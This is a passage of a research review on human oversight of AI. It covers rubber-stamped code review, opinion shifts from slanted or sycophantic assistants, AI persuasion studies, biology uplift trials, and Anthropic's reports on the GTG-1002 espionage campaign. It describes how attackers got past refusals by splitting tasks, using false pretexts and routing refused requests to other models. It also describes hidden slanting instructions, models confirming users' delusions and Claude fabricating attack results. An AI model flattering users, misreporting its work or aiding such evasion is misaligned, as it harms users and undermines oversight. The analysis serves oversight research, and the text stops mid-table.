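
### What happened to code review at one company

Software teams keep good records of oversight. Developers usually propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which a colleague can question, reject or approve before the code goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

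| | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that developers merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers wrote 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.46 times to AI itself, after allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell six points. The share of reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

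The merge rate can't show that the company wrote twice as much code and reviewed it just as well, because people stopped looking at many of the changes before merging them. Reverts are a better measure, since careless review should let through mistakes that someone later has to undo. But someone has to notice a mistake before reverting it, so reverts miss faults that appear a year later or that slowly make the code harder to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

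The percentages also understate how much code was merged unread. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because the number of developers writing them also grew. If 11% lacked a human review at the start and 32% at the end, the number without one grew about ninefold. The number without a written human comment roughly quadrupled.

Careful human review grew, but more slowly than the amount of code. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, largely because 1.5 times as many developers were reviewing. The median reviewer left written comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The load per reviewer also doubled, so the typical reviewer seems to have reviewed about the same number carefully each month and approved the rest with little scrutiny. Reviewers were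 no more lenient with AI's work. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

This is one company with generous AI budgets and a public target, and He and colleagues caution against treating it as typical. Evidence from open-source projects is broadly similar but harder to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents, though maintainers may have read some of them without recording it. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review, and those from people who didn't own the code went through faster than those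 from core members.

In apparent contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those from humans, and suggests that reviewers engage more actively with the agents' pull requests. But agents wrote 72% of the review comments that Duma and colleagues counted, so a long discussion may consist mostly of agents' comments. A study would need to count human comments separately to show how actively people engage.

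### Do the proposed remedies work?

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to support overseers, most of them untested on people who supervise agents. Some of the best evidence is for deliberate friction. A "cognitive forcing function" makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking them to write down their own first. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that these functions can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. Users tended to like them less, which gives companies competing for users a reason to remove them.

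Permission requests also add friction, but the approval figures show that a click achieves little. Friction probably works only if it is rare and requires more than a click. For example, an agent could ask the researcher how she expects graduate wages to have changed before showing her its figure. If she says they fell by 2% and the agent's figure is a 5% rise, she has a reason to check the source. This would take a couple of minutes for the three or four figures the argument depends on, but if the agent did it for every number in the report, she would soon start answering without thinking.

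The evidence for better displays is weaker, since Vaccaro and colleagues' two reviews differed on whether explanations help. Grouping related actions seems more promising. The agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes at once, so the person can judge each change in context. This fits the calculation about the forty paragraphs, where four checks gave most of the benefit.

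Yang and Ma (2026) propose in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* that a model should warn users more in fields they know less about. Given the profile of a specialist in language technology, their system added warnings to 1 of 30 questions on computing and to all 30 on medicine and law. With a literature professor's profile, it added them to all 30 on computing and to 22 of the 30 on medicine and law. No users took part, so the test shows that a model can follow a profile but not whether the warnings improve anyone's judgment. Users may also start to ignore a warning that appears on every medical answer, as they do with permission requests.

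Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, propose calling in reviewers only when automated checks find a risk, to save the reviewers' attention. In their example, if generated medication instructions give a different dose from the prescription, a reviewer must see them before the patient does. The researchers haven't yet tried the design with users either. Reviewers would also never see an error that the checks miss, unless someone samples the text that wasn't flagged.

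An AI critic goes further than a warning by reading another model's work and pointing out possible errors. Suppose a report has 1,000 passages and 10 of them contain mistakes. A critic that finds 9 of the 10, and wrongly objects to 5% of the sound passages, flags about 59 passages. A researcher can read those instead of all 1,000, but about 50 of the objections are false. She may stop taking them seriously, just as people stop reading permission requests. Reducing false alarms could therefore help her more than finding the tenth mistake.

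There is little direct evidence that critics improve people's oversight. Anthropic's classifier caught far more than the testers did, but it blocks actions rather than advising people, so the result is more relevant to replacing human reviewers than to helping them. At He and colleagues' company, automated review spread to most pull requests without a rise in the share of reverts. However, nobody measured what it caught, and He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues report progress in limited settings on using models to help oversee other models, but no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production. A critic may also have the same blind spots as the model it checks, especially if one company trained both on similar data.

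Rotation and rest deal with reviewers' fatigue. As a rough estimate from Anthropic's experiment, always replacing tired reviewers with fresh ones might raise the share of dangerous commands caught from 5% to 17%, but reviewers would still miss about five in six.

Regular practice without AI is the obvious way to prevent skill loss. Shen and Tamkin's results make this plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present no trial in which practice preserved overseers' skills. They suggest testing it by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the overseer finds. Airport security services already test screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. An employer would have to plant many errors over time to get a precise estimate, because an overseer who catches 16 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 60% to 95%.

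Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly with "comprehension audits". An independent auditor picks a piece of AI research or engineering, and the people responsible explain it without AI help, as in the oral examination for a doctorate. If they can't, the company has to pause any release that depends on it until they can. The number of audits follows from a short formula. If a share *f* of projects would fail and the auditor picks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

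1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one that fails. If only one in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits, so the method detects widespread ignorance much more reliably than a single dangerous gap. No company has tried it. Its best support is a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Audits would give the researcher a reason to read her agent's work, because someone might later ask her about it.

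### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system.

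These duties don't apply yet. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) explains that this year's amendments delay them until 2 December 2027 for many of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery and medical devices. Most coding and research agents would fall outside both groups.

The list covers much of what Mitchell and colleagues worry about, and it names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. But knowing about a bias doesn't stop people from having it, and Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether an overseer can realistically do all this at every decision. Jerry and colleagues find that the Act gives limited guidance on how to build effective oversight into a system. A company could provide a manual, a stop button and an hour's training, and claim to have covered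 every item, even if its overseers caught only one dangerous command in seven. A regulator might object that this isn't effective oversight, but Article 14 sets no catch rate that would settle the dispute.

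## Can the model end up steering the person?

Article 14 assumes that an overseer judges a system by her own standards. If working with a model shifts those standards, she may catch every error she looks for and still come to agree with whatever the model tends to write. Experiments show that a single short writing session with a deliberately slanted model can shift people's opinions. There is much less evidence about ordinary tools, and very little about whether closer coupling makes the shift larger.

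A channel that brings a model's work to a person also brings the model's framing, such as which causes the text mentions and what it treats as settled. Someone who writes mainly by choosing among branches supplies only about 1% of the text's information, so most of the framing comes from the model. Suppose the researcher hasn't decided whether AI caused the fall in graduate hiring. She types "Graduate hiring fell because" and the editor offers "firms automated entry-level work". She accepts it because it reads well. After she accepts a few more suggestions like it, her draft assumes a claim she was still unsure about.

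Her opinion may then shift to match the draft. The suggestions might contain arguments she hadn't considered, or she might defer to a model that seems to know the subject. She might also infer what she believes from what she has written, as self-perception theory in psychology predicts for people without firm views. If so, the interface matters a good deal, because it determines when a suggestion appears and how easy it is to accept.

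### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues gave the first demonstration in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The model had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society for half of the people it assisted, and that it is bad for the other half.

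At first, when a writer argued firmly for the other side, the model's suggestions followed the writer instead of the instructions. The researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to bring the model back to its assigned opinion. This fits Kees and janus's claim that a model without aims of its own continues from whatever the text contains. It also shows how easily a developer can add an aim the user never sees.

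People who wrote with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as the control group, who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted it by 0.19 in the other direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.22 means the average user of the favourable assistant viewed social media more positively than about 59% of the control group. The effect is small, but the whole task took about six minutes.

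Haste explains only part of the effect. People wrote 63% of their sentences without help and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Those who spent four to six minutes on their posts still leaned towards the assistant's side, though about half as much as those who finished in under 160 seconds. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed called its suggestions unbalanced.

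Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but it can't show how much any one person's opinion changed. A newer pair of experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues filled this gap. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments. Jakesch and three of his earlier co-authors worked on the new experiments, so they aren't an independent replication.

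In the first of the new experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. Some used an autocomplete tool whose suggestions, about 24 words each, favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the tool's position than the opinions of people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions, so adopting the tool's wording can't be the whole explanation.

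In the other experiment, researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who used the slanted tool shifted towards its position, while the control group's did not change. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift.

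This is a problem for the part of Article 14 under which overseers should stay aware of automation bias. But a general warning doesn't show the reader which sentence is slanted or what an unslanted one would look like. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning beside the biased suggestion would work. The way people treat permission requests is a reason not to assume it would.

Both teams deliberately slanted their models, and Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out what was possible. The researcher's ordinary assistant may lean less, or lean one way on wages and the other way on hiring, in which case the effects might partly cancel. The experiments also measured opinions soon after the writing, so they don't show whether the shift lasts.

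### When the model agrees with her

A model can also mislead someone by flattering and agreeing with her, a tendency called sycophancy. Unlike a slanted assistant, which moves people towards its own position, a sycophantic one encourages them to go further in the direction they already lean.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models validated users more often than other people did when judging the same situations. Users preferred these models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more. The Transmitter reports that participants were also more likely to return to the sycophantic models, and often called them "objective" or "fair" even when the models only echoed their views. Asking users whether an assistant is biased is therefore a poor test for sycophancy.

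*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment with a simpler task. People judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer 32.7% of the time when the system disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. This suggests that people would almost never reconsider if a model always agreed with them. That is harmless when they are right, but if the researcher is wrong about graduate hiring, an assistant that praises her argument takes away one of her chances to find out.

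Judging faces is very different from judging an economic argument, and the people in that experiment had no reason to care about the answer. Someone with a theory to defend might ignore a model that disagreed. Still, the result shows that disagreement can be useful even from an unreliable source, if the person checks it before changing their mind.

### How often it happens in real use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026), the largest study of ordinary use, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. It describes a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

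Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first, although she cares more about the forest. Or she might have it write her public comment and submit something that doesn't express her position.

Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for each of these outcomes. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one then rated the potential for each outcome in the remaining conversations, from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild and confirming a delusion counts as severe.

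| What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

The rate of 0.076% is about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of conversations about software development.

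These rates are rough. The classifier's ratings fell within one level of a person's rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Small errors also matter when the true rate is this low. If the system wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. The rates could instead be too low, because the first filter lost about a tenth of relevant conversations and people who regret following advice may never return to tell the model.

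Models most often distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought. Outright fabrication was rare. In some severe cases, people kept asking whether others were persecuting them, and the model answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". In cases about actions, people repeatedly asked for messages to send to a partner and apparently sent them as written. Some regretted it, and the summaries include the phrase "it wasn't me".

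Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may want to defer to someone or may not notice the problem, but they can't establish which is right. The ratings somewhat support the second explanation. Conversations in which a user had adopted a distorted belief also scored above average, while those with signs of misguided action, which often included regret, scored well below it. Many users had also asked for validation or a ready-made message, and may have liked getting what they asked for. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply.

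Training models on such ratings could make this worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial requests designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not reduce the number of disempowering answers and did not increase it much, so training with this preference model might leave the problem roughly unchanged.

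The study provides little evidence about coupling. It covers only chat, looks at each conversation separately, and can't track one person from day to day. The low rate for software probably reflects the subject, since programming rarely calls for a judgement about someone's partner, so it offers little reassurance about people who work closely with coding tools.

### Faster text, more persuasion

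Experiments on deliberate persuasion come closer to measuring the effect of bandwidth. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first posted June 2026 and since revised) compared leading models with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by providing information.

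The models beat every group, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers then coached the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also tried slowing the AI down, so that its replies were about as long as a debater's and took about as long to arrive.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds before replying | Shift compared with the unrestricted AI |
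|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points less |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points less |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points less |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters, so the unrestricted AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write and how fast. Over six replies, the unrestricted AI sends about 1,760 words, which the average adult needs more than seven minutes to read, while a debater sends about 320.

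With its extra words, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Across all the groups, human and AI, the total number of claims predicted how much people were persuaded better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at spotting false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

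In another experiment, people talked with an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked with the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked with a fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

Most of the persuasive effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked about the charity decided what to do with a new £1, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on that decision.

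The sizes of these effects should not be applied to a collaborative tool. The models were instructed to argue one side and win, whereas the researcher's assistant is supposed to help her work out what is true. She can delete its paragraph or ask it to argue the opposite case. She also knows her subject, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

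The finding about quantity is more likely to carry over. An assistant that sends her long, fluent drafts makes many claims quickly, leaving her little time to check each one. Claims that point in different directions may only inform her, but if a slant in the training data points most of them the same way, they might persuade her much as in the experiment, even if nobody intended it. She may also work with her assistant for hours every week, which could matter more than how persuasive any one conversation is, because the effect of one conversation fades.

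### Lost sleep and many branches

A few enthusiasts who were early users of Loom-style tools have written online about what it feels like to spend long hours with them. Their anecdotes can help researchers decide what to study, but can't show how common these experiences are.

Flipnash, the *Cyborgism* reader who lost the barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, had tracked branches with git, a tool programmers use to store versions of their code. Flipnash eventually shelved the project and wished someone had warned them first. Generated characters could say things that hurt a deeply immersed user. The model also tended to continue negative thoughts, so a user in a dark mood could get stuck in a dark branch. Users could easily lose sleep, which combined badly with a model that makes things up.

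Another reader had the opposite experience with the game AI Dungeon, feeling "more myself with it, not less". janus reported spending hundreds of hours with language models without psychological harm, but agreed that the practice is risky and thought only psychologically resilient people should take it up.

janus's point that continuations shown side by side make each one look arbitrary applies to immersion too. In a chat window, one steady voice answers, and it is easy to feel that somebody is there. Many branches weaken that illusion of a single speaker. janus found that this made the model's words less upsetting than the same words from a person. Even so, things that felt true still had an effect.

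That exception matters more for the researcher than the rule does. Branches help her judgement only when they differ on what she is deciding. Seeing eight branches may keep her from growing attached to a character, but if all eight attribute the fall in graduate hiring to AI, their agreement may look like confirmation, although they come from one model.

### Coupling or heavy use?

Flipnash used a tightly coupled tool late into the night, so either the coupling or the late hours could explain the lost sleep. The evidence on opinions has the same problem, because people who work more closely with a model usually also read more of its text.

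To separate the effect of coupling from that of heavy use, researchers would have to vary them independently. They could give everyone the same slightly slanted model and randomly assign people to work with it sentence by sentence, choose among eight branches, or edit a finished draft. Within each group, some people would use it for twenty minutes and others for an hour a day over several weeks. The researchers would record how many of the model's words each person read and measure everyone's opinions weeks beforehand and again months later. If coupling matters in itself, the opinions of people who work sentence by sentence should shift more than those of people who read equally many slanted words in finished drafts. If only heavy use matters, the difference between interfaces should disappear among people who read the same amount.

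A few studies have varied parts of the interface. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment on standardized tests, a third group read the model's arguments as a plain list before writing. According to Dolan, autocomplete shifted people's views more than the list did. This is the best evidence that the interface matters. However, people saw the list only once, while the suggestions kept arriving as they wrote, so the result could come from timing, repetition, or having to respond to the suggestions. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier work in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced opinions more than shorter ones, but longer suggestions also contain more of the model's text.

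Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with a restricted AI has a similar limitation. The restriction made replies shorter and slower. People received about the same number of replies, so they also read far fewer words in total. The drop in persuasion could therefore be due to the narrower channel, the longer delay or the smaller amount of text.

The closest coupling is a brain implant that also writes to the brain, but there are only simulations of this. MIT Media Lab's *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes one in which a language model stands in for the person and a second system alters its internal activity. Badly aimed changes lowered performance more than well-aimed ones raised it. We may learn little about people from this result, since random interference is more likely to break any working system than improve it.

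No published study seems to have compared Loom, suggestions while typing and live voice conversation using the same slanted model and the same amount of exposure. The experiment wouldn't need new technology, because an autocomplete tool and a branching editor can already run on the same model. A five-point opinion survey takes a few minutes. Following people for months would cost more, but without it, researchers would again measure an effect that may mostly be gone by the following year.

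## Do the same tools help attackers and speed up AI development?

Tools that help researchers get more out of a model could also help people do harm with it or build a stronger model sooner. The evidence on attackers is mixed. In a large laboratory trial, novices with chatbots completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. But hackers have used agents to run long operations, giving the agents only minutes of direction at a time. Most of the figures on AI development come from one company, Anthropic, and the clearest gains are on work that a benchmark can score.

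### From a model's score to a person's success

Developers often test models for dangerous knowledge, and leading models now beat experts on several biology benchmarks. The score alone doesn't measure the risk, because a person who wants to do harm with a model's help still has to get the right answer from it, understand it and carry it out. In Bean and colleagues' experiment on health advice, most of the models' knowledge never reached people's final answers.

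Suppose that a person's chance of completing a step is:

chance of success = *m* × *e* × *u*

Here *m* is the chance that the model can give a correct answer, *e* is the chance that her questions elicit it, and *u* is the chance that she understands it and can apply it. If *m* is 0.9 and the other two are 0.5, she succeeds 22.5% of the time. A perfect model would raise that to 25%. An interface that raised *e* to 0.8, for instance by asking her what she had left out, would increase her chance of success to 36% with the same model.

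The numbers are invented, and the three chances aren't independent, since someone who can't ask the right question will often fail to recognise the right answer. But the example shows how a developer could test a model carefully at release and still miss a large increase in risk a year later, when someone builds a better way to use it.

### What novices managed in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift with real laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could search the web, and 77 people chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The study had five tasks, which together modelled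 making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions for reaching the goals.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). One more success in the group with models would have made the two rates almost equal.

In other results, people who had the models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks and estimated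 that models made a person 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have either lowered or raised the chance of success.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% with them. At the completion rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

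Participants did not get the full benefit of the models' abilities. Those with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image, even though judging the health of cells is partly a visual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models themselves also fell short, giving usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often making mistakes on a task that depended on exact genetic sequences.

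People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. This is evidence against the idea that more contact brings more uplift, although the heaviest users may have been those who were struggling. The quality of the contact could still matter. Hong and colleagues suggest that hands-on skills may be easier to teach by demonstration than by text, and that models may need better interfaces, such as augmented reality, to help novices more. Thinking Machines Lab is building the kind of model that watches through a camera and speaks up when it sees a mistake, but the trial did not estimate the effect of such a tool.

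The trial also can't show what newer models would do. Its upper limit of 2.62 applies to models from mid-2025, used mostly in a browser by people with four hours of training, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating that limit as a worst case. But uplift may also be lower outside the trial, because real users usually face safety classifiers and because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials.

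### How little direction an attack needed

Computer attacks need no physical skill, so an agent can carry out far more of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

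Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from one stage to the next and decided which stolen data to keep. In one stage, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the figures were two to six hours and five to twenty minutes. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter runs, the operator's work made up about 3 to 5% of the total working time in these stages. Anthropic puts the human share of the total effort higher, at 10 to 20%, presumably because that figure also includes setting up each campaign.

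According to Anthropic's summary of the case, each campaign had perhaps four to six critical decision points. If each was a simple approval, the operator conveyed at most six bits per campaign through these decisions. Choosing targets conveyed more, but an ordinary keyboard was easily fast enough for that. More bandwidth would have helped this group very little, because its advantage came from delegating the work.

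A better interface might still ease one problem for the operators. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. So the attackers had to check every result too, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The percentages are Anthropic's own estimates, based on the volume and timing of requests, and the company can see only the use of its own models. Its first announcement gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, which it later corrected to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower rate is too fast for someone typing each request, so the main conclusion still holds.

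A broader study found no sign that a user's choice of interface indicates how dangerous they are. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the user was, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Accounts that used only the chat window, only the programming interface or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable scores. Users' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation.

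GTG-1002 scored 100, although its range of techniques was no wider than that of many medium-risk users. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and link one stage of an attack to the next. Scaffolding widens the channel between the model and other machines, but not necessarily the one between the model and the person.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that better interfaces make attackers more capable. Users chose their own interfaces, and 80% used Claude Code, leaving only about 170 who didn't. The study also covers only people whom Anthropic caught and knew a good deal about. An attacker who needed fewer suspicious requests because a better interface helped them a lot might not appear in it.

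Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. In most of the cyber operations it describes, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence about typical misuse.

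### Which safeguards still work on a persistent user?

A person who stays closely involved can respond to each safeguard. When a model refuses a request, she can reword it, split it into harmless-looking parts or supply the forbidden part herself. GTG-1002's operators broke their attacks into small technical tasks and claimed to work for a security company. They and their software kept the overall plan, so the model received only fragments of it.

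Refusing individual requests therefore doesn't reliably stop a user who keeps trying. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of harmful requests, and a user submits ten versions of one. If each attempt is independent, she has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. But on average she also leaves nine blocked requests on her account, and each further attempt makes her easier to detect for an investigator who reviews the account as a whole.

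Refusals can still limit what a persistent user gets. In one case in the 2026 report, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about making bird flu better adapted to mammals. Anthropic doesn't claim the scientist intended harm. Classifiers blocked this kind of work on the company's stronger models, so all of it took place on the weakest ones, whose help Anthropic judges was mostly clerical. Refusals are less effective when another capable model will answer. In another case, a platform for virologists automatically sent another developer's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

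Close work with a model produces a long record, which gives the provider more to monitor. GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually exposed it, though only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Users can leave less of a record in each session by spreading their work over many sessions, as a weapons group in Yemen did. The company's safeguards blocked many of that group's requests but not all. Monitoring also fails if the provider keeps no data or the user runs the model herself. One Chinese military researcher in the report ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude.

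Account checks have mostly delayed misuse rather than prevented it. Several of the users worked from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services and got in through resellers or disguised connections. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform, its operator was back within days. Resellers also make monitoring harder. One account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so their messages all appeared to come from a single user.

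The case for limiting access is strongest for dangerous biology, because this approach doesn't depend on inferring users' intentions from their messages. In two cases about toxins, the classifiers allowed most of the work by design, since the same research could lead to medicines. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users. It already has a verification programme for people who defend computer systems, and it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards. This finding is consistent with the claim that restrictions work, but misuse may also have gone undetected.

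Checking credentials wouldn't be enough to decide whom to trust. The people in the biology cases were working scientists, at least one of them at what Anthropic calls a credible institution, and they would probably have passed a simple check. A trusted-user programme would have to look at what the work is for and who funds it. Honest researchers would then wait longer for access, and those without a well-known employer might never be admitted.

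### Why a safety tool might not help safety

A tool can increase risk even when the people using it mean well, not only when someone with bad aims misuses it. Kees and janus wanted to speed up alignment research without speeding up capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. The aim of helping alignment research more than capabilities research is called differential acceleration.

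Suppose safety researchers need another 15 years to learn how to control very powerful AI, and developers need 10 to build it. A tool that doubles the speed of both groups cuts these to 7.5 and 5 years. Powerful AI still arrives first, and everyone has half as long to prepare for it. If *a* is how many times faster the tool makes safety work and *b* is the same figure for capabilities work, safety finishes first only if:

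*a*/*b* > years needed for safety / years needed for capabilities

In this example, the ratio has to be above 1.5. If only safety researchers used the tool and it doubled the speed of their work, they would finish 2.5 years ahead. They would lose that lead if developers also adopted the tool and worked a third faster.

*Cyborgism* calls this kind of dual use "the weakest link" in its account of what could go wrong. Kees and janus described alignment research as wordy, philosophical and often out of contact with reality, and capabilities research as experimental, mathematical and driven by quick trial and error. They hoped that a tool for developing arguments in prose might so help alignment more. But they also thought that capabilities researchers succeed without understanding much about intelligence, and so might benefit a great deal from thinking better.

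They proposed increasingly strict barriers. Tool builders could avoid public demonstrations and make tools that take effort to learn. If that wasn't enough, they could keep the code private and control access. If the risk still seemed too great, they should be ready to abandon a line of work or close the whole project.

Kees and janus expected the mild barriers to work much less well the more a tool speeds up research. A tool that makes its users twice as productive gives outsiders a reason to copy it, even from a vague description. Making a tool hard to learn also puts off the alignment researchers it is meant for. Under strict secrecy, fewer people can test the tool or report that it doesn't help. The code for Loom, their main example of a good tool, is public, so the stricter barriers no longer apply to it.

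### What Anthropic reports about its own work

The best-documented speedups of AI research in 2026 come from agents at a company that does both kinds of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives figures from inside the company:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | low single digits before February 2025 | over 80% in May 2026 | it counts lines, however easy they were to write |
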